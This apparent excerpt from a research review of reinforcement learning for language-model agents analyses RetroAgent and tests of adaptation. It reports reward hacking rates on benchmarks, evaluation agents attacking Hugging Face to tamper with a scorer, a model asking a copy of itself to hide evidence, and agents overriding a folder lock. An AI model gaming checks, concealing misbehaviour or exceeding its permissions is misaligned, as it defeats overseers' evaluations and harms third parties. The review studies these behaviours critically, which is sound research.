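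A training run that scored these tasks as in the last row of the table would have rewarded the cheating.

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, searched for cheating in runs that had already passed published benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro, a collection of software problems, they counted a passed task as a violation if at least one passing attempt had deliberately exploited the benchmark. Agents often did this by finding the reference solution in the project's version history. The paper also cites earlier results from METR, in which o3 hacked the reward in 30.4 per cent of runs on one set of tasks and 0.7 per cent on another, possibly because the agent could see the scoring function in the first set.

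The share of violations rose from 24 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73 per cent for Claude Fable 5, and from 2 per cent for GPT-5.1 to 68 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It then fell to 11 per cent for Fable 5.1 and zero for GPT-6 Astra. Part of this fall could be an artefact, because a model that stops cheating may fail the task and so no longer be counted. Luo and colleagues therefore compared the two Fable models on only the 36 tasks that both had passed. Fable 5 had violations on 67 per cent of these, so most of the improvement remained. Differences between the runs in access to version histories and the internet may also have contributed to the fall.

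### Lower rates and their possible meanings

Developers have also reported declines in reward hacking. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, as summarised by the online digest *Reward Hacking*, gives a hacking rate of 37.5 per cent on impossible coding problems, against 45.0 per cent for Opus 4.6. With a prompt that discouraged hacking, the rates were 20.0 per cent for Mythos Preview and 37.5 per cent for Opus 4.6. On impossible tasks in a graphical interface, the same kind of prompt lowered Mythos Preview's rate from 13.3 to 3.8 per cent, but Opus 4.6's rate was higher with the prompt (31.6 per cent) than without it (24.0 per cent).

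The newest comparison comes from Gray Swan, an AI security company that funds its own public tests. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, GPT-6.2 Astra reward hacked in 0.8 per cent of cases across 25 scenarios, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in 4.1 per cent, Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Reward hacking is therefore not inevitable in frontier models, at least in these scenarios.

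A low rate of detected cheating may mean that a model cheats less or that it hides its cheating better. METR raised this concern about future models after OpenAI shared incidents of misbehaviour by GPT-5.6 Sol, including an attempt to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that such behaviour was still easy to see, and wrote that a sharp drop in observed misbehaviour might worry it more.

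In July 2026, while OpenAI was running a cybersecurity evaluation, a large group of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a general way to cheat on the evaluation within four hours. They tried to make their cheating look legitimate because they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would reject answers they had plainly obtained by cheating.

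The most common reason the agents gave for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. Some sought solutions to particular tasks or access to shared computing resources. Deceiving people rarely seemed to be a goal. Many agents already had a way to get the answers, so their remaining goal seemed to be a favourable verdict from the scorer. OpenAI's report drew partly on this investigation, so it does not independently confirm the motive. Written reasoning may also omit what actually drives a model's behaviour. Most of the activity came from an unreleased model, and GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for roughly 5 per cent.

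### Whether training caused the behaviour

Over-optimising verifiable rewards would be expected to produce agents that pursue a favourable verdict, but other causes could produce the same behaviour. The most direct evidence on the effect of training comes from Thaman's comparison of two DeepSeek models with the same architecture and pretraining. DeepSeek-V3, which its developers then trained mainly on example responses, had an exploit rate of 0.6 per cent. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which they trained by reinforcement learning alone, had a rate of 13.9 per cent. The difference appeared in all four kinds of task.

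Reinforcement learning may have taught R1-Zero to take shortcuts, or the examples may have taught V3 to avoid them, so Thaman treats the result as an association. The OpenAI models follow the same pattern, from 0.9 per cent for GPT-4o to 11.8 per cent for o3. However, they differ in much besides reinforcement learning, as do the model families that Helff and colleagues compare.

R1-Zero also produced correct results more often than V3 (81.2 against 77.8 per cent). Some of these results may have come from copied answers, but the figures do not show the fall in true performance that over-optimisation requires. A test of finished models cannot show whether such a fall occurred during training.

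Context alone can also make a model cheat. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and forbade them to write code just to pass it. Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7 per cent of the time when they worked alone. When the instructions added that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, single agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Agents in teams that did not get this sentence and saw no teammates' work cheated in 4 of 68. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated. The model's weights did not change, so further training cannot explain the increase, although earlier training may have made the model responsive to such cues. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

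Some apparent gaming may be a misunderstanding, as in the gridworlds, where models without further training often scored badly on a goal that nobody had told them. The published cases are also a poor guide to how often such behaviour occurs in ordinary use, because researchers build tempting shortcuts into benchmarks and investigations focus on serious incidents. Identifying over-optimisation would require comparing the reward with an independent measure of success throughout a frontier model's training, which only developers can do.

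## An agent rewarded for improving on its own record

RetroAgent, a method from Zhang and colleagues, is the most explicit trial of rewarding an agent for continuing to adapt. After every attempt, the agent reviews what it did, which produces a score and a written lesson. Training adds the score to the reward for success, and the agent may read the lesson before later attempts at similar tasks.

### One training iteration

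In the waterproof sneakers example, the agent attempts the request eight times. In four of those attempts, it sees the request along with lessons that a retrieval program has picked from earlier attempts at similar requests. Zhang and colleagues leave the other four without lessons so that the agent keeps exploring on its own.

The same language model then reads the record of each attempt and fills in a form. The WebShop form lists four subtasks: searching, applying filters, selecting an item and completing the purchase. The model marks each as completed or incomplete, and the share marked completed is the attempt's progress score, $\phi$. The Sokoban form has six subtasks, including pushing any box to a new square and getting at least one box onto a target. The model also states whether the attempt succeeded and writes a short lesson, for example that a generic search missed features the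 shopper required.

The intrinsic reward compares the progress score with the agent's record on the task:

$$R^{\text{int}} = \max(0,\ \phi - \Phi)$$

$\Phi$ is the highest success rate among earlier groups of attempts at the same task. It starts at zero and never falls. Suppose a task has five subtasks and the agent completes three of them but fails overall, so $\phi$ = 0.6. If two of eight attempts succeeded in the best earlier group, $\Phi$ is 0.25 and the failed attempt earns a reward of 0.35. Once a group with six successes out of eight has raised $\Phi$ to 0.75, the same failed attempt earns no reward.

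A successful attempt earns an extrinsic reward of 10 and a failed one earns 0, so the intrinsic reward, which is at most 1, is small by comparison. Zhang and colleagues credit both rewards to every step of the attempt and add them up, with each step counting for 5 per cent less than the one before. For an attempt of $T$ steps, the total is

$$G = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} 0.95^{\,t}\,(R^{\text{ext}} + R^{\text{int}}).$$

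GRPO then computes each attempt's advantage from these totals in the usual way and updates the weights. The program also stores the eight new lessons, raises $\Phi$ if this group set a record, and adjusts its estimate of how useful each retrieved lesson was.

On WebShop, a failed attempt can never score higher than a successful one. A successful attempt takes at least three steps (search, open a product, buy) and totals at least 28.5, while a bonus of 1 per step can never total more than 20. The bonus matters most when all eight attempts fail, because ordinary GRPO learns nothing from such a group. If one failed attempt earns a bonus of 0.35 and seven of the same length earn none, dividing by the standard deviation gives that attempt an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single success among eight would receive.

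At the other extreme, $\Phi$ reaches 1 the first time all eight attempts at a task succeed, and the agent never receives a bonus for that task again. RetroAgent's intrinsic reward can therefore help an agent find a first solution, but it gives the agent no incentive to look for a better one after that.

### What the record measures

The reward doesn't compare an attempt with the agent's earlier progress, because $\Phi$ records successes, whereas $\phi$ measures progress. An agent that has never completed a task has a $\Phi$ of zero, so it earns 0.75 whenever it completes three of four subtasks, even if they are the same three every time. Zhang and colleagues write that the reward favours improvement over repeating partial behaviour, but this is true only after some successes have raised $\Phi$. GRPO limits the problem somewhat, because eight attempts of equal length with the same bonus all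 get an advantage of zero.

In practice, $\Phi$ may seldom have risen above zero. Each task has its own record, which matters only if the agent meets that task again. Training on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, and on WebShop lasted 150 steps with a batch size of 16. If that means 16 tasks per step, the agent worked on 2,400 tasks on each benchmark, counting repeats. *What and When to Distill* (2026), which uses both benchmarks for training, lists 3,827 tasks for ALFWorld and about 12,000 instructions for WebShop. If tasks were drawn at random from sets of this size, only about 26 per cent of the 2,400 draws on ALFWorld and 9 per cent on WebShop would have been repeats. In every other case, the bonus would equal $\phi$.

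Zhang and colleagues don't report how often tasks recurred, and they may have used smaller training sets. It is therefore unclear how far they tested a reward for beating one's own record and how far they tested the more familiar idea of partial credit for partial progress.

### Choosing which lessons to reuse

Showing the agent the lesson from the most similar task every time would keep a few lessons in constant use and ignore the rest. RetroAgent instead scores each stored lesson $i$ by

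$$S_i = \alpha\, s_i + (1-\alpha)\left(u_i + \sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n_i}}\right)$$

and retrieves those with the highest scores. The similarity $s_i$ compares the current instruction with the one that produced the lesson, using numerical representations of the two texts, and the program discards any lesson below 0.4. The utility $u_i$ estimates how often attempts succeed when the agent has read the lesson. The last term favours lessons that the agent has seldom used, since $n_i$ counts how often the program has retrieved this lesson and $N$ counts all retrievals. It comes from the upper confidence bound, a standard method for deciding when to try uncertain options. Zhang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.7 by default.

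Suppose there have been 1,000 retrievals so far. One lesson has a similarity of 0.9, a utility of 0.6 and 25 retrievals, and so scores 0.97. Another has a similarity of 0.7, a utility of 0.5 and only 4 retrievals, but scores 1.03. The program ranks the second lesson higher, although the first is more relevant and has the better record.

Utility has less influence than the formula suggests. Every lesson's utility starts at 0.5, and each use moves it only 5 per cent of the way towards the latest result. After five uses it is still between 0.39 and 0.61, and with this method the program retrieved most lessons only about five times. The choice of lesson therefore depends mostly on similarity and on how little the agent has used the lesson.

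The WebShop results fit this calculation. The starting version of GRPO succeeded in 74.7 per cent of tasks. Choosing lessons by similarity alone lowered the success rate to 70.1 per cent, and adding utility gave 69.5 per cent. With the term for seldom-used lessons, it rose to 78.6 per cent. The two weaker methods varied a lot between runs (standard deviations of 5.5 and 8.7 points), so the size of the harm is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues found that RetroAgent did better with $\alpha$ at 0.3 than at 0.7, which they attribute to utility. But a lower $\alpha$ also gives more weight to trying unfamiliar lessons, so the result doesn't show whether that or utility helped.

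### Two versions of the review

In the *in-context* version, the model writes its review from a prompt that states whether the attempt succeeded and includes an earlier attempt with the opposite outcome for comparison. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to check a sample of the lessons for events that had not happened. The comparison reduced the share of lessons mentioning such events from 8.8 to 3.8 per cent for failed attempts and from 15.1 to 11.9 per cent for successful ones. An agent trained with ordinary GRPO succeeded 72.9 per cent of the time when given lessons written with a comparison, and 70.3 per cent when given lessons written without one.

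The *RL-trained* version receives neither the outcome nor a comparison. The model has to judge for itself whether the attempt succeeded, and training rewards it for being right:

$$R^{\text{reflect}} = R^{\text{ext}} \cdot \mathbf{1}\{\text{the verdict is correct}\}$$

The last factor is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Because the formula also multiplies by the task reward, a correct verdict receives a reward of 10 after a success and 0 after a failure. The progress score and the lesson have no separate reward for accuracy. REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes a text more probable in proportion to its reward, then updates the same weights that control the agent's actions.

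Zhang and colleagues train the review because the in-context version became less accurate as the agent improved. When they gave the RL-trained version an earlier attempt for comparison, its verdicts became more accurate, but the agent's success rate on WebShop was 77.1 per cent, compared with 82.3 per cent without the earlier attempt. They suggest that the model had learned to infer the outcome from differences between the two attempts and was no better at judging a single attempt.

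### Results on four benchmarks

Besides ALFWorld and WebShop, Zhang and colleagues used Sokoban and MineSweeper, both on six-by-six boards. Sokoban had two boxes, and in MineSweeper the agent had to uncover every safe square on a board with three hidden mines. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives average success rates in per cent over three runs.

| Model and method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | MineSweeper |
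|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, GRPO | 77.3 | 66.9 | 11.2 | 39.3 |
| Qwen, GiGPO | 90.8 | 72.8 | 21.9 | 41.1 |
| Qwen, RetroAgent in-context | 91.7 | 78.9 | 32.6 | 47.9 |
| Qwen, RetroAgent RL-trained | 95.6 | 82.3 | 38.3 | 48.2 |
| Llama, GRPO | 72.7 | 67.6 | 12.2 | 42.4 |
| Llama, GiGPO | 90.9 | 77.7 | 13.5 | 48.2 |
| Llama, RetroAgent in-context | 93.1 | 71.9 | 39.1 | 52.3 |
| Llama, RetroAgent RL-trained | 91.4 | 80.5 | 24.5 | 59.9 |

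With Qwen, the RL-trained version beat GRPO by 8.9 to 27.1 points. The GRPO variant GiGPO has no intrinsic reward and no stored lessons, yet on ALFWorld it achieved about three quarters of RetroAgent's improvement over GRPO. RetroAgent's lead over GiGPO was larger on WebShop (9.5 points) and Sokoban (16.4 points). At least some of the GiGPO figures come from earlier papers, so differences in set-up may explain part of the gap.

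The Llama results are less consistent. In-context RetroAgent did worse than GiGPO on WebShop, and the RL-trained version did much worse than the in-context version on Sokoban. On ALFWorld, the RL-trained version was only half a point ahead of GiGPO, whose results had a standard deviation of 3.6 points. Zhang and colleagues suspect that training the review interfered with training the actions. In every column, at least one version of RetroAgent beat GiGPO, but a developer would not know in advance which version to choose.

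On WebShop, increasing the model's size from 7 to 14 billion parameters raised success rates by only 1.3 to 1.6 points across the methods Zhang and colleagues compared.

### Where the WebShop gains came from

Zhang and colleagues measured each component's contribution only on WebShop. All rows after the first include discounted returns, the sum over steps that gives $G$. Figures after ± are standard deviations.

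| Training with Qwen | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.9 ± 1.2 |
| GRPO with discounted returns | 74.7 ± 2.7 |
| Intrinsic reward added | 79.7 ± 3.1 |
| Lessons added | 78.6 ± 1.6 |
| Both added, in-context review | 78.9 ± 3.6 |
| Both added, RL-trained review | 82.3 ± 1.6 |

Discounted returns account for 7.8 of the 15.4 points by which the best version beat GRPO, although they involve no review, record or memory. Zhang and colleagues don't explain why discounting helps so much. Discounting normally favours quick success because later rewards are worth less, but their formula gives every step of a successful attempt the full reward, so longer successful attempts earn more. A successful purchase earns 45.2 if it takes five steps and 80.3 if it takes ten.

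This could counteract the decline in searching that Yao and colleagues saw as they trained their WebShop agent. Eight successes also no longer cancel out, because the longer ones receive positive advantages and the shorter ones negative advantages. But an agent could earn the extra reward by clicking around before it buys, which doesn't help the shopper. Zhang and colleagues do not report how long the attempts were, so their results don't show whether either happened.

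Adding the intrinsic reward raised success by another 5 points. With three runs per method, this gain is about twice the standard error of the difference, so it is promising but uncertain.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a reward that used the actual outcome, 1 or 0, in place of $\phi$. It achieved 75.0 per cent, and they conclude that the agent's own progress estimates provide richer information than outcomes alone. But any difference in performance between this reward and no intrinsic reward would be due to chance, because the two produce the same updates. Using the outcome multiplies the total reward for every success in a group by the same factor and leaves every failure at zero, and GRPO cancels that factor when it divides by the group's standard deviation.

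Two other comparisons would be more useful. Rewarding $\phi$ without subtracting $\Phi$ would show whether the agent's record matters. The second comparison would replace $\phi$ with random numbers. *Retrospective Progress-Aware Self-Refinement for LLM Agent Training* (2026), which also has agents estimate their progress in hindsight, uses random progress values as a control in its prompting tests. If random values in RetroAgent's reward worked nearly as well as $\phi$, the benefit would come from giving failed attempts different rewards, not from the agent's judgement.

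In the in-context version, combining the intrinsic reward with lessons did slightly worse than using the intrinsic reward alone. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two may interfere with each other. The combination did better when they also trained the review. Without that training, this version's success rate fell from 82.3 to 75.8 per cent, about one point above GRPO with discounted returns, even though the agent still had both the intrinsic reward and the lessons.

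Training the review may help by improving the scores and lessons. It may also help directly, because learning to recognise a correct purchase could teach the shared model something about making one. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) relies on the second possibility. It fine-tunes a model on its own written explanations of past attempts, not on the attempts themselves or any reward. Training the review without the intrinsic reward and the lessons would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Zhang and colleagues did not try it.

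### How much the agent learned for itself

If the lessons improve results only while the agent can read them, training has not removed the narrow policy. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested the trained agents without access to the stored lessons. Success on WebShop fell from 78.9 to 76.8 per cent for the in-context version and from 82.3 to 77.1 per cent for the RL-trained one. They call these drops minor and conclude that the agent had largely absorbed the feedback into its weights.

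The loss of 5.2 points is a third of the RL-trained version's lead over GRPO. Without its lessons, this version was only 2.4 points ahead of GRPO with discounted returns, which is within the variation between runs. WebShop therefore provides only weak evidence that RetroAgent produces a better policy rather than a similar policy with useful lessons.

Zhang and colleagues also measured how many tasks the agents solved when they had several attempts.

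| Method | One attempt (%) | Two attempts (%) | Three attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 66.9 | 87.8 | 97.1 |
| RetroAgent, RL-trained | 82.3 | 93.0 | 99.0 |

RetroAgent's lead shrinks from 15.4 points to 1.9. The larger lead still matters to a shopper who can order only once, but the GRPO figures cast doubt on the diagnosis of premature convergence. An agent stuck in one bad routine would fail at the same tasks repeatedly. If every task had the same 66.9 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, three attempts would solve 96.4 per cent of tasks. GRPO's result is close to that, so its failures on WebShop seem to come more from inconsistency than from an inability to find certain products.

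This argument doesn't extend to Sokoban, where GRPO succeeded in only 11.2 per cent of tasks. A first solution is hardest to find there, and partial credit should help most. RetroAgent's gain was also largest on Sokoban, but without separate tests of each component, we can't tell how much of it came from discounted returns.

### Variety and training cost

The variety of the agents' attempts on WebShop gives more direct evidence about exploration. Zhang and colleagues measured that variety with the Vendi score, which can be read as the effective number of different items in a collection. The score is 1 if all the attempts are the same and rises as they become less alike.

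| Method | Successful attempts | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen | – | 1.89 |
| GRPO | 1.85 | 1.71 |
| Intrinsic reward only | 2.04 | 1.82 |
| Lessons only | 2.13 | 1.97 |
| RetroAgent, in-context | 2.01 | 1.78 |
| RetroAgent, RL-trained | 2.20 | 1.94 |

GRPO reduced the variety of failed attempts, as one would expect if training narrows behaviour. All four methods with intrinsic feedback produced more variety than GRPO, which supports the claim that they counteract this narrowing, but the increases are modest and reported without margins of error. Lessons increased variety more than the intrinsic reward did, although the reward's stated purpose is exploration. The scores also do not show that variety caused the higher success rates, since the intrinsic reward alone led to less variety than lessons alone but slightly more success.

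An easier way to get more variety is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose less probable words more often. Zhang and colleagues trained at a fairly low temperature of 0.4 and don't report trying a higher one.

Zhang and colleagues' detailed example of learning is less encouraging than they suggest. In it, the in-context agent is asked for an officially licensed pink T-shirt in a small youth size at step 65 of training and again at step 150. At step 65 it bought a flamingo costume shirt without choosing a colour. At step 150 it bought a Mickey Mouse shirt with all the right options. They credit the improvement to lessons the agent had retrieved. One lesson was that earlier search terms had not matched the available products, yet the agent entered exactly the same search as before. Both times it opened the first product in the list, which at step 150 happened to be suitable.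 This behaviour is close to the rule that Yao and colleagues wrote by hand as a baseline. A single example can't show how the agent usually behaves, but this one shows little sign of a wider search.

Each training step takes longer with RetroAgent than with GRPO, because the model has to write a review of every attempt, but RetroAgent needs fewer steps. On WebShop, the in-context version matched GRPO's best result at step 65 of 150 and the RL-trained version at step 73. Even with the slower steps, they reached that level in 46 and 32 per cent less time than GRPO. Discounted returns may account for part of this saving too, since adding them alone to GRPO raised it well past its original result. All experiments ran on four Nvidia H200 processors.

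### What the propositions prove

Zhang and colleagues also give a theoretical argument that the intrinsic reward promotes useful exploration. They call an attempt $\delta$-*valuable* if its progress score exceeds the record by at least $\delta$. Let $p_\delta$ be the probability that a policy produces such an attempt, and let $J_{\text{ext}}$ and $J_{\text{aug}}$ be its average reward without and with the bonus. Then

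$$J_{\text{aug}} \geq J_{\text{ext}} + \delta\, p_\delta.$$

In their proof, Zhang and colleagues note that every valuable attempt earns a bonus of at least $\delta$ and no attempt earns a negative one. They infer that, of two policies with the same extrinsic reward, training favours the one that produces valuable attempts more often. This doesn't follow, because $\delta$ is only the minimum bonus for a valuable attempt. Suppose $\delta$ is 0.1, and one policy beats the record by 0.1 in half its attempts while another beats it by 0.5 in a fifth of its attempts. The first policy's average bonus is 0.05 and the second's is 0.10, so training favours the second. By definition, the reward favours a higher average excess of $\phi$ over $\Phi$.

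More importantly, the definition of "valuable" depends entirely on the agent's own score. If the agent gave itself full marks for every failure, every attempt would count as valuable until $\Phi$ reached 1, and the inequality would still hold. The proposition therefore shows that the bonus favours a high $\phi$, but not that a high $\phi$ means real progress.

A second proposition, true by construction, states that $\Phi$ never falls and that only attempts above it earn a bonus. The drawback is that a lucky group can set a record that the agent does not repeat for a long time, during which failed attempts that make useful progress earn little or nothing.

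The results about lessons need stronger assumptions. One theorem assumes, without proving, that reading lessons makes a valuable attempt more likely. If lessons raise the probability from 0.2 to 0.4, for example, using them in half the attempts gives an average of 0.3. Another result shows that reinforcing an attempt made with lessons also makes that attempt more probable without them, provided the two situations call for similar changes to the weights. The test without stored lessons suggests that this carry-over is only partial.

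Another theorem shows that lessons can reduce how many policies the agent must try to identify which strategy works. The theorem assumes that the lessons reveal the difference whenever two theories of the task predict different rewards. A lesson that misidentifies the cause of a failure would violate this assumption, and a check using GPT-4o found that some lessons described events that had not happened.

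The evidence that $\phi$ is accurate also comes from GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues had it score the subtasks in a sample of WebShop attempts and treated its scores as correct. When the agent had an earlier attempt for comparison, its scores were closer to GPT-4o's and distinguished early progress from total failure more clearly. This is some evidence that $\phi$ measures what a stronger model would score as progress. But GPT-4o used the same record of the attempt as the agent, so it could not detect a mistake that the record doesn't show, such as buying a shoe that leaks despite its description.

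### Which failure the experiments address

RetroAgent's success rates come from the same kind of automatic check as its extrinsic reward. This hardly matters for Sokoban and MineSweeper, because the true objective is to put every box on a target or uncover every safe square, so an agent can raise its score only by getting better at the game. These benchmarks can show whether an agent settles for a poor policy, but they give it almost no opportunity to over-optimise the reward.

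A WebShop purchase can pass the check and still disappoint the shopper, but Zhang and colleagues did not measure how often this happened. The rise from 66.9 to 82.3 per cent means that more purchases passed the check, but the share of accepted errors among them may have risen or fallen. The experiments therefore bear on premature convergence but do not test for over-optimisation.

There is no reason to expect the review to correct the verifier's errors, since the in-context version learns the outcome from the verifier and the RL-trained version is rewarded for agreeing with it. If the agent buys a leaking shoe whose listing contains the right phrases, both the verifier and the review will probably treat the purchase as a success. The agent may then store a lesson that recommends the same approach, and the retrieval program may return that lesson when the agent shops for other products. To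 test this, researchers would need to audit accepted purchases against a stricter standard throughout training, as Zhang did for Python programs, and compare RetroAgent with GRPO at the same acceptance rate.

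## Tests of adaptation when the environment changes

An agent that keeps adapting should be less brittle than one that follows a fixed routine, because it can change its approach when something it relied on stops working. To test this, researchers have to change the environment and see whether the agent recovers.

### When the best agent never stops learning

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) calls a reinforcement learning problem continual "if the best agents never stop learning". Go is not usually considered continual, because an agent that has mastered the game has nothing left to learn.

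Their formal definition starts from a set of fixed policies, called a *basis*. For a neural network, the basis might contain every possible setting of the weights. An agent learns by switching between these policies in response to experience, and it stops learning once it behaves like the same one forever. A continual learning agent never stops. A problem is continual if every best-performing agent is a continual learning agent, which implies that no policy in the basis is optimal.

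Abel and colleagues illustrate this with an environment that has ten versions, each with different rewards and a different best policy. At every step the version has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing, and the agent is not told when it does. They compared two agents that used Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action. One kept the size of its updates constant, while the other gradually reduced it to zero. Over 250 runs, the agent with constant-size updates earned more reward on average, which Abel and colleagues call unsurprising.

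Whether an agent counts as a continual learner depends on the basis. For example, a language model may have fixed weights but read notes on its earlier attempts. If the basis contains all settings of the weights, this agent has stopped learning, since one setting determines everything it does. If the basis contains only policies that ignore the notes, the agent is still learning as long as new notes keep changing its behaviour. Abel and colleagues accept this dependence and argue that practical limits, such as the size of network a designer can run, usually suggest a sensible basis.

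The definition also assumes that the reward captures everything the designers want. It judges agents by that reward, so if the reward is a proxy, the "best" agent may be the one that never stops finding new errors that earn reward.

### Adapting with and without new weights

A language model agent can adapt during a single attempt by trying something else when a command fails. It can also adapt across attempts if it reads a record of what went wrong before. In both cases the weights can stay fixed, because the new information is in the model's context, the text it reads before acting. Further training can also adapt the agent by changing its weights.

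Adaptation through context is fast, but the context can go out of date, as Run and Ding (2026) point out in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*. In a stable environment, more experience usually gives the agent more evidence about the same task. After a change, an old note may mislead the agent, though it may become useful again if the old conditions return. Run and Ding therefore argue that average scores on new tasks are not enough to show adaptation, and that researchers should also measure how well agents recover after a change and whether they reject outdated evidence.

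*No Time Like the Present* (2026) updates an agent's weights during an attempt by training it on the text of its own interaction. Because the agent writes part of that text, it can end up training on its own repetitions, so the method makes repeated content count less. On household tasks in ALFWorld and software bugs in SWE-bench Lite, this worked better than training on everything or training only before the attempt.

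### Breaking one assumption of a successful run

*When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of recovery. It studies terminal agents, which complete tasks by typing commands on a computer. Such an agent may save its result in a certain folder, assuming it can write there. Singh and colleagues make the folder read-only but leave the instruction and the grading scripts unchanged. The agent has to discover the change and find another way to finish.

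A pipeline called AGNI automates this, using GPT-5.5 at every stage. GPT-5.5 first attempts the original task several times. The pipeline then examines these attempts for assumptions that the instruction doesn't mention, and proposes changes that would break one of those assumptions. A change may affect what the agent can observe, what it can do, what it is permitted to do, or how the system responds.

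The pipeline keeps an altered task only if the original reference solution fails and a revised one passes. GPT-5.5 must also solve the altered task at least once, and its successful attempts must show that it adapted to the change. The pipeline discards the task if any attempt shows reward hacking. Singh and colleagues built test sets of 140, 118 and 87 task pairs from three existing collections and gave seven models five attempts at every task. The table shows success rates in per cent on the original and altered tasks.

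| Model | Endless Terminals | TB-Lite | Terminal-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
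| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
| Average | 84.1 → 53.4 | 63.6 → 37.6 | 56.2 → 39.8 |

Every model did worse on the altered tasks, and a high score on the originals did not guarantee a small drop. On Endless Terminals, GPT-5.4-mini scored higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash on the original tasks but 12 points lower on the altered ones. GPT-5.5's scores on the altered tasks are somewhat inflated, because the pipeline had removed those it never solved. The changes also affected the other models' strategies. Between 90.7 and 99.0 per cent of attempts encountered the altered component, and at most 2.7 per cent succeeded by bypassing it.

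Part of the drop comes from extra difficulty rather than a failure to adapt. When Singh and colleagues told the models exactly what had changed, but not what to do about it, the models recovered 71.7 per cent of the loss on Endless Terminals. The other 28.3 per cent remained even though the models knew about the change.

Most failures occurred even though the model had noticed the change. According to a GPT-5.5-based judge that labelled each step of the attempts, GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 recognised that something was different about equally often (80.6 and 80.0 per cent), but GPT-5.5 went on to revise its strategy in 77.5 per cent of attempts and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1 per cent. Weaker models more often repeated the command that had failed. More time to reason raised GPT-5.4-mini's score on the altered tasks from 41.5 to 61.9 per cent, whereas Kimi-2.6 did best at medium reasoning effort.

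Singh and colleagues judge success by whether the final result passes the grading scripts, and they count restoring write access to the locked folder as a valid adaptation. The lock was only an obstacle in their test, but a company administrator might lock a folder on purpose, and restoring access would then override a restriction. They acknowledge that an agent can complete a task through harmful actions or by violating constraints, so evaluators should also examine the agent's actions. This matters especially for altered tasks, because Thaman found that agents take more shortcuts when the legitimate route becomes longer.

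### Training on altered environments

Singh and colleagues then trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 8,000 terminal tasks. One run used only ordinary tasks. In two others, half the tasks were altered versions, made from different tasks than the ordinary half in one run and from the same tasks in the other. The table shows success rates in per cent on the Endless Terminals test set. The last column is the altered score divided by the original score.

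| Training | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Share of success kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3 | 7.1 | 20 |
| Ordinary tasks only | 56.9 | 11.1 | 20 |
| Half altered, from different tasks | 56.2 | 27.6 | 49 |
| Half altered, from the same tasks | 59.8 | 29.5 | 49 |
| The same, with labelled actions | 64.3 | 37.9 | 59 |

Training on ordinary tasks alone widened the gap in success between original and altered tasks from 29 to 46 percentage points. Singh and colleagues conclude that such training does not improve adaptation. But the model's success rate on altered tasks was a fifth of its rate on original tasks both before and after training, so it did not become proportionally more brittle. A second training algorithm, also used only on ordinary tasks, raised this share to 38 per cent, so some training methods improve recovery even without altered environments.

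Adding altered tasks more than doubled success on new altered tasks and barely reduced success on the originals. The improvement carried over only weakly to the harder TB-Lite tasks, where success on altered versions rose from 2.7 to at most 5.0 per cent.

In the last row, the model also had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying, but the reward still depended only on the final result. Singh and colleagues then rewarded the labelled steps too, using three *process rewards*, which depend on how an agent works as well as on whether it succeeds. Two of these left success on altered tasks almost unchanged, at 38.0 and 38.8 per cent, while a reward for "diagnosed exploration" lowered it to 25.1 per cent. All three changed how often the model used each label.

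These results suggest that an agent learns to adapt when its tasks require it, and that rewarding steps that look like adaptation adds little. The process rewards depended on labels that the model gave its own actions, much as RetroAgent's bonus depends on the agent's own progress score. The two methods differ in many other ways, however, and Singh and colleagues tested the process rewards on only one model. They also trained the agent on short tasks with one hidden change at a time, and caution that this doesn't show that it would adapt reliably to several changes or in open-ended use.

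### Learning to use a failed attempt

In *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train agents to adapt across attempts at the same task. Their method, LaMer, is a form of *meta-reinforcement learning*, which rewards an agent for learning a new task quickly. The agent gets up to three attempts and stops when it succeeds. After a failure, it writes a reflection, which it can read in the next attempt along with the record of what it did.

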